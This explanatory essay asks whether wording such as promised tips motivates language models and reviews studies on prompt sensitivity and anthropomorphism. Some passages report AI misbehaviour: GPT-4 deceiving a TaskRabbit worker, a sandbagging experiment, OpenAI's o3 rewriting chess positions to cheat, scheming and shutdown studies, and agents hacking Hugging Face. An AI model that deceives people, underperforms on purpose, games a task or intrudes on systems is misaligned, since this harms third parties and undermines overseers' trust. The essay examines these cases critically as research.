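# Do prompts motivate language models? Anthropomorphic and simpler explanations of prompt effects

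## Two kinds of explanation for a prompt effect

A prompt is the text a person gives to a large language model, the AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model's answer depends on the prompt's wording as well as its task. Some of the wording that changes answers resembles an appeal to a worker, such as a promise of money, a threat, or a remark that the user's career is at stake. People who see such a change often say that the model tried harder. That may be a fair description, or it may be anthropomorphism, which *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) defines, following earlier psychologists, as attributing humanlike motivations, intentions and emotions to non-human things.

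In a small experiment in December 2023, a user of the social network X, posting as thebes, asked ChatGPT for the code of a simple convnet (a type of neural network often used on images) in PyTorch, a programming library. One version of the prompt also included the sentence "I'm going to tip $200 for a perfect solution!", though nobody paid a tip. Answers to that version were 11 percent longer on average than answers to the version without the offer, according to Mashable's *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*. Each average came from five answers, and Search Engine Journal called the test informal and unscientific.

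Explanations of a result like this fall broadly into two kinds. One attributes a desire to the model, and the other relies only on what the model has learned about text. A third explanation, that the model writes as a motivated character would, combines elements of both.

### How a prompt becomes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw usually involves chance, one prompt can produce many different answers. The prompt stays in the text throughout, so a sentence in it about a tip can affect every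 line of code in the answer.

The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it better predicts the next token in a vast body of human writing. The result is a base model, which just continues text. Goedecke points out in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs* that a base model given a question might continue with more questions.

Post-training turns the language model into an assistant. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a common method in which people rank answers, and developers train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This favours answers that follow instructions or have other traits the raters happened to like.

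A tip promised in a prompt reaches the model as a few more tokens of text. A trained model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so the promise doesn't reinforce behavior the way a reward does during training.

### The effect as a difference of averages

Since answers vary from one draw to the next, a single pair of answers shows very little. A prompt effect is a difference between averages:

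E[score | prompt B] − E[score | prompt A]

Here E stands for the expected value, the average over a very large number of sampled answers. The score can be anything measurable, such as length or correctness. If it is a yes-or-no property of the whole text, the expected value is the probability that an answer has that property. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) recommends thinking at the level of the whole text, because people usually want to know how a prompt affects topic or style, not individual tokens.

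Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, define the effect in nearly the same way, with the task held constant: E[Y(t) − Y(t₀) | X = x], where Y is the score, t the new prompt, t₀ the baseline prompt and x the query. They fix x because people tend to write elaborate prompts for hard tasks, so elaborate prompts can look harmful in a log of past use when the tasks were just harder. The formula also allows the effect to differ between tasks, so a gain on coding questions need not carry over to arithmetic.

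Writing out the average shows where an effect can come from. If y stands for a possible answer, then

E[score | prompt] = Σ P(y | prompt) × score(y)

and the prompt effect becomes

Σ [P(y | B) − P(y | A)] × score(y).

A prompt can change the average length of a model's answers only by changing how likely each answer is, because a given answer has the same length whichever prompt led to it. As an invented example, suppose a model gives either a 300-word answer or a 500-word one, and the promise of a tip raises the chance of the longer one from 30 to 50 percent. The average length then rises 11 percent, from 360 words to 400, although the model could already produce both answers without the tip.

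"The prompt shifted the probabilities" is true of every prompt effect, even one caused by a model's real desire for money, so saying it doesn't explain the effect. The disagreement is over why the probabilities shifted.

With five answers per prompt, it isn't even clear that they did. If individual answers typically vary in length by 20 percent, two five-answer averages will typically differ by about 13 percent by chance alone.

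### If the model wants the tip

The motivational explanation is that the model, like a paid worker, wants the tip, or perhaps the approval that a tip signals. The promise would then make a good answer worth more to the model, so it would put more of its ability into the task. This explanation can be right only if the model has an internal state that works like a want, the promise acts on that state, and the model leaves some of its ability unused when nobody offers it money.

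In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models puzzles that economists use to measure human effort. They found that promising a bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy, and argued that models have "no effort margin to adjust" because each query triggers a fixed computation.

The measurement does not fully support the argument. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, but the number of tokens varies, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Belotti and colleagues set the reasoning effort to "high" for every model that had the setting, which would be pointless if the amount of computation could not vary. Their result is good evidence that this bonus made no difference on these puzzles. It does not show whether some other wording could improve a model's performance, or whether any improvement would involve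 the model wanting something.

### If learned patterns are enough

The distributional explanation does not depend on the model wanting the tip. In training, the model learned which texts tend to follow which, and how to respond to instructions. The sentence about the tip changes the text before the answer, which changes which answers are likely. This can happen in several ways, and more than one may apply to the same prompt.

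The most obvious explanation is that the prompt implies an instruction. The sentence that thebes added offers $200 for "a perfect solution", so it also asks for effort. A model trained to do as users ask could respond by commenting the code more and covering more cases, and the money might contribute nothing. Comparing this prompt with the one containing "I won't tip, by the way" doesn't isolate the effect of the money, because the second prompt doesn't ask for perfection.

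Wording can change what the task appears to be. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) kept the questions, models and sampling procedure the same and varied only the instructions, for example by asking for the supporting facts first instead of a direct answer. The models' judgments and choice of evidence shifted. The researchers stress that a systematic shift is not necessarily an improvement. Models may likewise give longer replies to the tip prompt because it appears to make a slightly different request.

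A prompt can also work more subtly, by association. If offers of payment in the training text tend to precede long and careful replies, the model will have learned the connection. The clearest demonstration that a cue can work this way uses web addresses rather than offers. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on documents headed by their web addresses, then on plain documents for the last tenth of training. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model got 60.9 percent of questions right when they were preceded by the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent when they were preceded by that of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts. The trivia site's address made the model more likely to produce the kind of text found on such a site, where answers are mostly correct, so there is no need to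 say that the address motivated the model.

In the same study, Gao and colleagues also tested a model with ordinary training, using addresses made up to suit each test. Its average over ten tests barely changed, going from 55.7 to 55.8 percent. A cue helps only if training has associated it with something useful. It is plausible that training has done this for tips, but a longer answer doesn't show that it has.

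A prompt can also change the format or length of an answer without changing how well the model solves the problem. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) tried two incentive wordings on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published parameters. One praised caution and the other praised confident, concise answers. Each condition used the same short calculations and had 24 runs. Under the cautious wording, the model hedged more, and its hidden reasoning grew by about 550 characters while the visible answer got shorter. Accuracy was identical at the medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, it was 19 out of 24 against 16, a gap that chance could easily produce.

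When the score is the length of the response, as in the tip test, the entire effect is a change of format. Length can also affect accuracy. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so a prompt that gets it to write out more steps may lead to more correct answers, also without the model wanting anything.

The last route is distraction. Text that is irrelevant to the task can still change the answer, often for the worse. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, found that ChatGPT's answers after "I won't tip by the way" resembled its answers after promises of a tip, so the mention of tipping may have mattered more than what the user offered. The resemblance weakened as the promised tip grew, which suggests that the amount had some effect.

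These routes are well-grounded possibilities, but researchers often don't know which one produces the effect in a given case. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), a study of emotional framing, describes the causal mechanisms behind such cues as still underexplored.

### If the model is writing a character

The character explanation starts from the fact that much of the training text is about people or written by them. To predict such text well, a model has to predict what people do, which depends on what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a man named David has long wanted the same job as a former colleague, who now asks him for a reference. The model continues the story with David writing a lukewarm one. It could hardly have written that ending without some representation of David's ambition, which belongs to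 the character rather than to the model.

On this view, the assistant in a chatbot is also a character. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines one particular character, "the Assistant", and that users mostly interact with it. A programmer offered a $200 tip for perfect code will probably take more care, so a model that predicts what such a programmer would write gives careful code a higher probability. The motive in this explanation belongs to the character rather than the model. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* similarly accepts talk of a chatbot's mental states as shorthand for what is true within the fiction.

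The character need not be fixed in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a game of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. Ask it to reveal the object, regenerate the reply, and it will sometimes name a different one that fits all its earlier answers equally well. They conclude that a model keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation proceeds. One can put this idea in the same notation as before, with c for a character:

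P(y | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(y | c, prompt)

A promised tip could change the first factor by making it more likely that the writer is a paid professional, or the second by giving the same writer a reason to take more care. The formula is a way of organising the idea and doesn't require the model to store a list of characters.

Under this account, but not under plain association, the effect should depend on who is supposedly answering. Money should matter to a human freelancer and perhaps not to an AI assistant. Belotti and colleagues tested a version of this by telling the models that they were human participants in an experiment, and the bonus still made no difference. This is some evidence against the character explanation, at least for puzzles. But a character can't solve puzzles that the model itself can't, and most of the models did badly on some of these puzzles, such as counting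 the zeros in a large grid, under any instructions.

### Why the explanations can overlap

The character explanation starts with a distributional claim, that the model learned from text how motivated people write and that the prompt makes this kind of writing more probable. It adds that the model may internally represent what the character wants or feels, and that this representation may help to produce the answer. Anthropic researchers have found internal representations of emotion concepts that influence the behaviour of one Claude model (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). If something similar mediated the effect of a tip, "the wording shifted the probabilities" and "a represented motive shaped the answer" would both be true, and the second would be the more detailed description.

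Pointing out that a model only predicts tokens is therefore no argument against motives. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls that kind of reasoning the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a set of hammers hitting strings, but it still produces harmony. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a higher-level description is correct for a given prompt because it is possible. The web addresses in the experiment by Gao and colleagues changed the answers, and explaining that effect doesn't require a motive.

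The motivational and character explanations disagree about whether a want belongs to the model or to the character it plays. The model's own want should persist when the character changes, whereas a character's want should change too. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in the user's voice, in which a coin flip decided between a task that Claude usually prefers and one that it usually avoids. The model gave the outcome that led to the preferred task a probability of 88 percent, and the other outcome 1 percent. Across 50 such messages, Sonnet 4.5's base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds. So something like the Assistant's preference appeared even when the model was writing as the user. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

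*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that there can be little difference between playing a part and doing the job once a model acts in the world, as when a chatbot playing a helpful assistant makes a plan and actually buys the tickets.

These explanations are all claims about what causes behaviour, and none depends on whether a model feels anything when someone offers it money. Sofroniew and colleagues make the same distinction. They use "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour caused by internal emotion representations, and they state that these do not imply subjective experience. A model could write a longer answer because it represents a motive, without feeling anything, and any feeling it did have might not affect the answer.

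## Why researchers warn against reading motives into models

For fifty years, AI researchers have objected to explanations that read human motives into programs, such as saying that a model tried harder when a change of wording improved its answer. Their objections concern the names researchers give to what models do, the way observers judge behaviour, the direction of research, and the beliefs of the public. Some of these objections have much better evidence than others, and those who defend the use of human terms have serious replies.

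### Names that pass for explanations

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his argument that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". The name assumes what the researcher ought to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that it does part of what understanding involves.

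The same substitution works on claims about prompts, such as the claim that ChatGPT wrote longer code after the offer of a tip because it put in more effort. Replacing "effort" with G0034 gives the claim that the offer raised the model's G0034, which made the answer longer. If the longer answer is the only sign of G0034, the explanation is circular. "Effort" explains something only if it leads to a further prediction, for example that the same offer also raises accuracy on problems the model sometimes gets wrong.

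Mitchell makes the same complaint about benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, one of which is called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When models beat the human scores on tests like this, headlines announced that machines were better than people at reading or understanding language, although models could score well on many of the tests by using statistical shortcuts. Models have improved enormously since 2021, but a test's name is still no evidence of what it measures, so a score called "motivation" would need the same scrutiny.

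In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) make a related criticism of interpretability, the study of how models work internally. They argue that the field treats abstractions and statistical artifacts as if they were concrete things. If they are right, a researcher who labels a pattern of activity "fear" because it accompanies texts about fear may have named only a correlation. Researchers can partly answer this criticism by altering the pattern and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotion concepts. A change would show that the pattern affects behaviour, though the label could still be wrong.

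Users make a similar mistake. ELIZA, a simple chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, gave some users the impression that it understood them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines the ELIZA effect as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins, after long conversations with Claude, asked what it was like to be Claude. Claude professed uncertainty but called the conversation "genuinely engaging". Its response to the text of a novel Dawkins was writing then moved him to tell Claude that it was conscious. Dawkins's question alluded to a famous philosophy paper, which Gleick assumes was in Claude's training data, so a thoughtful-sounding reply was likely whether or not any experience lay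 behind it.

A prompt about someone's career can create the same impression. Suppose the answer begins with a promise to take special care because so much is at stake. That promise is part of the output that the prompt made more likely, so it isn't independent evidence of why the rest of the answer changed.

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever defend attributing agency to modern language models, arguing that ELIZA's apparent agency soon wears off in conversation, while a modern model's doesn't. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might produce a stronger ELIZA effect. That seems right, but it also means that good conversation can't show whether a model has agency or lacks it. Evidence would have to come from experiments on what models do and on what happens inside them.

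Another defence is that human terms are harmless shorthand. Mitchell replies that shorthand can unconsciously shape how even experts think. Goedecke makes a stronger defence: post-training restricts a model to the kind of text a single personality might produce, so words for personality fit it well. Calling OpenAI's GPT-4o more obsequious than its o3 is a quick way of saying that 4o more often writes text people would find obsequious. This is fair for traits, because "obsequious" summarises how a model tends to write. But saying that a model "wanted the tip" gives a cause for its response, and a model could write with a stable personality even if the tip affected its response in some other way.

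### Clever Hans and the signing apes

Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans amazed crowds by stamping out the correct answers to arithmetic problems. Hans was responding to a cue that his trainer gave unknowingly, not doing arithmetic. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) retells the story as a warning to AI researchers. It fits prompt effects well because Hans did give the right answers, and people were wrong only about how. In the tip test, the unnoticed cue may have been the request for perfection.

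People need few cues to see motives in something. Viewers of a classic animation by the psychologists Heider and Simmel saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the same tendency with text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

The main comparison in *Lessons from a Chimp* is with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The researchers hadn't worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance, so they couldn't tell whether she had invented a phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for a success, then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed the trainers unconsciously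 prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange, which fitted the simpler explanation that he had learned to keep signing for favourite things, more or less at random, until they arrived. Funding for the research stopped after Terrace published his findings.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same faults in research on AI "scheming", which means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the site TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would agree. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

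In an experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to answer questions wrongly if the right answer might give away dangerous information, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out the much less worrying possibility that models tend to follow instructions. The same tendency can make a model do better when a prompt tells it to, so neither result needs a motive to explain it.

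They also propose changing the scenario used in the test. In some studies of scheming, including several on shutdown, a model receives two conflicting goals and wavers between them, which sounds sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better might waver in the same way, and that wouldn't seem alarming. For a prompt that offers a tip, the equivalent change is to keep the request and remove the offer of money.

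These are mostly complaints about missing controls, and a missing control doesn't show that the simpler explanation is correct. Summerfield and colleagues say they aren't dismissing the possibility of scheming. They accept, for instance, that OpenAI's o3 often tried to cheat at chess, attempting to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 percent of games. The history of ape language doesn't always support the sceptics either, since, as they observe, a non-human agent, an AI system, did eventually master language. AI researchers can also run the same prompt thousands of times with one sentence changed, an advantage Terrace didn't have.

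Their argument about identity is more open to dispute. They compare a model to an actor, whose behavior on stage reveals little about the actor's own desires, and they doubt that "pretending" means anything for a system without a single identity. But post-training gives a model a fairly consistent character, and in the coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues, something like that character's preferences persisted in another voice. The actor comparison is a good reason to test whether an apparent motive survives a change of role, but it can't be used to predict the result.

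### When predictions justify talk of motives

Summerfield and colleagues use the term "intentional stance" for people's tendency to attribute beliefs and desires to animals and machines, and treat this tendency as a source of error. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who coined the term, meant it as a method. As Freire and colleagues explain, the method is to treat a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals when this is the most effective way to predict and explain what it does.

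*Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move by the chess program better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers", even though Stockfish doesn't think. Goedecke was writing after OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can act on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described the agents as a succession of "civilizations", an account that the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called "dangerously misleading" (Hurley, 2026, *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*). Goedecke sides with Patel. During the hack, some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, some planned while others carried out the plans, and some refused to cooperate. Goedecke argues that these behaviours all make sense if AIs are broadly human-like, whereas people who see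 only a computer program need a new theory for each one.

This is a strong argument against banning human terms, but it is weaker support for any particular motive, because an account that covers both cooperation and refusal is too flexible to have predicted either in this incident. Goedecke's better evidence is that some writers expected coordinated, self-sacrificing AI agents as early as 2009, before anyone had seen them.

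The Stockfish comparison also sets motives against a weak alternative, since nobody proposes to explain a prompt effect by listing multiplications. The real alternative to "the model wanted the tip" is "the model followed the request for a perfect solution", which also predicts that taking away only the money should leave the answers much the same. In the puzzle experiment by Belotti and colleagues, someone who assumed that models want money would have predicted wrongly.

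Goedecke doesn't claim that successful predictions reveal an inner state, and compares saying that an AI wants something to saying that Amazon does. Goedecke adds in a footnote that anyone who expects "stochastic parrots" trained on human text to act like humans already holds the human-like view. Under this broad definition, the character explanation counts as human-like, and perhaps the distributional one does too. The intentional stance can therefore justify saying that a model acts as if it wanted a tip, wherever that predicts its behavior well, but it can't establish the stronger motivational explanation.

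### Human assumptions in research

Human comparisons can also affect which ideas researchers try. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, first measured how common such comparisons are. They used AnthroScore, which hides the words for the AI system in a sentence and has a small language model estimate which pronoun belongs in the gap:

A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

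A score above zero means a human pronoun fits better. Ibrahim and Cheng counted the papers whose abstract had at least one sentence that scored above zero. Among 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 34 to 40 percent over the two years. Among papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40 to 48 percent. In an older collection of papers on language technology, it rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022.

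The exact levels are not very reliable. In *AnthroSet*, Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025) tested AnthroScore on 600 hand-labelled passages and found that it missed much of the anthropomorphic language. It caught under 2 percent of phrases like "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities", although they used a stricter cut-off than Ibrahim and Cheng did. Even their human annotators, all with expertise in linguistics, agreed poorly when borderline cases were included. The upward trend is more credible than any single figure because the measure stayed the same. Part of the increase may reflect that AI systems now answer questions and hold conversations, which makes human verbs hard to avoid.

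Counting anthropomorphic words can't show that they do harm, so Ibrahim and Cheng make that case by examining five assumptions they think lie behind the words. They suggest alternatives to each.

| Area | Assumption | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best for models | Feeding in raw bytes instead of parts of words |
| Alignment | Models must reason about human values to be safe | Detailed specifications, or methods from control engineering |
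| Evaluation | Human-style tests show what models can do | Tests for weaknesses peculiar to models |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour reflects human-like intentions | Treating it as role play and studying the training data |
| Everyday use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Structured forms of input |

Ibrahim and Cheng's best example of a prompt effect is the instruction "Think step by step", which improves models' answers to complex problems. Although it sounds like advice to a student, they explain it as pushing the model towards the parts of its training text where people write out solutions. They cite a study in which demonstrations made of random tokens helped as much. If that holds generally, the sensible content of the advice isn't what improves the answers. Yet many current models still do their reasoning in written language, and Ibrahim and Cheng say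 comparisons with people helped researchers find this technique, even if those comparisons may be wrong about why it works.

A wrong explanation can also lead people to try the wrong improvement. Suppose a prompt that offers a tip for a perfect solution gets a better answer. Someone who believes the tip motivated the model will try a larger tip, while someone who suspects that asking for a perfect solution helped will try to specify the task better. Ibrahim and Cheng similarly argue that the word "sycophancy", used for models' tendency to flatter and agree, encourages people to try to reduce it with prompts about independence or self-assertion. This is plausible, but they show only that other approaches look promising, not that treating models as humanlike delayed those approaches. They also recommend using both anthropomorphic and non-anthropomorphic thinking.

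### Effects on the public

Many critics worry more about the public than about researchers. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie warn that human-like descriptions can hide important limitations of AI systems. Guillaud's *Désanthropomorphiser l'IA* (2026) reports that Bender and Inie want writers to describe what a system does and to attribute actions to the people who use it. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026), Williams and Tobin-Miyaji of the privacy group EPIC add that describing AI in human terms worsens the harms of generative AI and lets large companies control the debate about regulation.

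Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested some of these causal claims in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took published articles on language models and recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, and edited each into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading seven or eight pages of this text, participants answered questions about blame for AI's harms, human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

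Hou and colleagues analysed 815 responses using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When the two technologies were combined, the data favoured no difference between the human and mechanical wording on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The evidence was weaker for language models alone. Seven measures favoured no difference, five were inconclusive, and one, on whether AI will match human teachers, weakly favoured an effect. Another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and was clearly more negative afterwards about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. A single reading session could therefore change people's views, but the choice of wording made little difference.

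The result counts against the fear that describing models in human terms quickly shifts blame from companies to machines, because the combined measures of responsibility were among those for which the evidence favoured no difference. Goedecke similarly argues that if OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, the fact that they were human wouldn't have excused OpenAI.

The study doesn't show that describing AI in human terms is harmless. Hou and colleagues note that the effects could build up over time, and 89 percent of their participants had already used a chatbot, so many had probably seen such language before. The survey didn't ask whether AI systems want things or try harder when offered rewards, the beliefs most relevant to prompts. The study also excluded people with a background in computer science or AI, so it can't show whether researchers mislead themselves, as Nim's trainers did.

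### A burden of testing

These warnings don't prove that a claim about a model's motives is false. People see motives so easily that their impressions are poor evidence, but a given model may still have something that works like a want. Finding out requires investigating the model, just as people learned the truth about Clever Hans by investigating the horse. McDermott's "until proven innocent" puts the burden of proof on the person who uses a word like "motivated". Someone who says that a prompt motivated a model should be able to point to a result that a simpler explanation wouldn't predict. Morgan's Canon, an old rule in animal psychology, sets much the same standard, though sceptics can also be too quick to deny real abilities.

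The simpler explanations need testing too. Calling an effect a "learned association" can explain as little as calling it "effort" if nobody has checked that the effect disappears when the supposed cue is removed. To test either explanation for the $200 tip, researchers need at least a pair of prompts that ask for equally good work and differ only in the money.

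## Prompt changes that carry no motive

Removing a colon from a prompt can change a language model's answers, even though it can't make anyone care more about the task. The effects of such changes are a baseline for judging the effects of tips and emotional appeals. If trivial rewordings can move a model's accuracy by five points, a five-point gain after the promise of a tip is weak evidence that the model wanted the money.

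### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much accuracy depends on formatting alone. They used 53 tasks in which a model chooses from a fixed set of answers, such as naming the kind of stereotype in a short passage. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or more solved examples and a new case, laid out with labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". For each task, they kept the examples and their order the same and varied only the punctuation after the labels, the spacing, the capital letters and the style of any numbering. They called the gap between the best and worst formats the spread:

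spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy, over equivalent formats

With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points across several open models, and the largest was 76 points, on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats and a maximum of 56.

In their most extreme published example of a single change, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on the stereotype task from 4 to 83 percent. That task has four possible answers, so random guessing would get about 25 percent right. A model that had merely stopped trying shouldn't do much worse than that, so the colons were probably pushing the model towards particular wrong answers.

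The same change could also help on one task and hurt on another. Adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 8 to 64 percent on one task, while removing the space raised it from 42 to 62 percent on another. These are hand-picked cases, and most single changes did little. Sclar and colleagues sampled such changes at random. When they counted the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, 11 percent of the changes moved accuracy by at least five points. When the model's text had to begin with the right answer, 24 percent did. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

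### Wrong instructions and random labels

In other early experiments, changing what the prompt meant hardly affected accuracy. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models could tell if the first sentence in a pair implied the second. They wrote more than 30 templates to go around the sentences. Some contained the right question, some contained a wrong one, such as whether the text was sports news, and some contained only an irrelevant remark, such as a warning about boiling bonito flakes for too long. Others added no words.

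Most of the models were trained on between 4 and 256 labelled examples in each format, and they learned as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. GPT-3, which was given 16 examples in its prompt, showed the same pattern. T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, needed no examples. It scored 78 percent both when asked whether the second sentence was justified and when asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that actually answered the grammar question would have scored about 53 percent.

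The models generally did far worse when the template added no words, so they weren't just ignoring the prompts. Adding a sentence about fish stock, or perhaps just the punctuation that came with it, therefore improved their performance. If the extra sentence had been about somebody's career, the improvement could easily have looked like the result of motivation.

Meaning mattered in other ways. When Webson and Pavlick swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in the expected answers, one small model's median accuracy was 22 points lower after 32 examples. T0++ also did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind, although some misleading prompts worked just as well as good ones.

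Experiments with solved examples gave a similar result. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a positive film review might carry the label "negative". They tested six language models, each with two scoring methods, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels typically lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

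Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups Min and colleagues tested. With the standard scoring method, scores were 5 to 16 points lower when the labels were random English words than when they were picked at random from the task's own labels. They conclude that examples mainly indicate what kind of text and answers the task involves, while the ability to do the task comes from pre-training.

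That conclusion has limits. On one dataset of financial phrases, a model lost nearly 14 points with random labels, and the researchers cite later work in which systematically reversed labels substantially reduced performance. But the experiment shows how a prompt can bring out an ability the model already has by making the task easier to recognise. Better answers after a change of prompt don't necessarily mean the model was holding back before.

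### Familiar wording

One possible reason why some wordings work better is that they resemble the text a model trained on. Researchers can rarely count every similar phrase in the training data, so Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, used perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

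perplexity = [P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]^(−1/n)

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, each based on the tokens before it. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. It would also be 4 if the model split its probability equally between four tokens at each step. If the last token is an odd word with a probability of 1/64, the product falls to 1/4,096 and the perplexity doubles to 8.

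Gonen and colleagues made at least about a hundred versions of the prompt for each task, mostly by automatic paraphrasing, and compared the model's accuracy with each prompt's perplexity, which is lower for more familiar wording. When OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, sorted news articles by topic, the correlation was −0.77, so more familiar wording was strongly associated with higher accuracy. On other tasks the link was weak or absent, with correlations of −0.04 for judging grammar and +0.14 for judging film reviews, so familiarity is at best part of the explanation.

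Low perplexity may not cause the better results even where the two are strongly correlated. In a translation task, prompts that put the words in quotation marks had both lower perplexity and better results, so the quotation marks may have produced some of the correlation. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) still describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

The news task also shows how easily someone could attribute the effect of a wording change to effort. OPT-175B got 41 percent right when the prompt asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71 percent when it asked for "the most accurate label". The second prompt sounds like an instruction to try harder, and perhaps the request for accuracy did help. But it also makes clearer that the answer should be a category. The two scores aren't enough to determine which difference mattered.

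### How sensitive newer models are

The models in these experiments are now very old. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 198 PhD-level science questions. They asked every question 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

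GPT-4o did 61 points better on one question with "Please" than with "I order", and 63 points better on another with "I order". Across the whole test, these differences nearly cancelled out. When a question counted as correct if most of its 100 answers were right, "I order" was ahead by about 4 points for GPT-4o, which could be chance, and "Please" was ahead by about 6 points for GPT-4o-mini.

Unlike a colon, politeness could conceivably motivate a model. But if "Please" had made GPT-4o try harder, it should have improved performance fairly generally. Instead, it hurt performance on some questions as much as it helped on others. This may be partly because Meincke and colleagues set the model to choose the most probable token each time. Where two answers were almost equally likely, a slight change in probability could reverse nearly all 100 results for that question.

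Removing a line that told the model how to format its answer lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times by 9 points, and GPT-4o-mini's share by 12. Neither model's score changed significantly when a question counted as correct if the model got it right in a majority of the 100 trials. The formatting line therefore made correct answers more consistent, but didn't clearly increase the number of questions the models usually got right.

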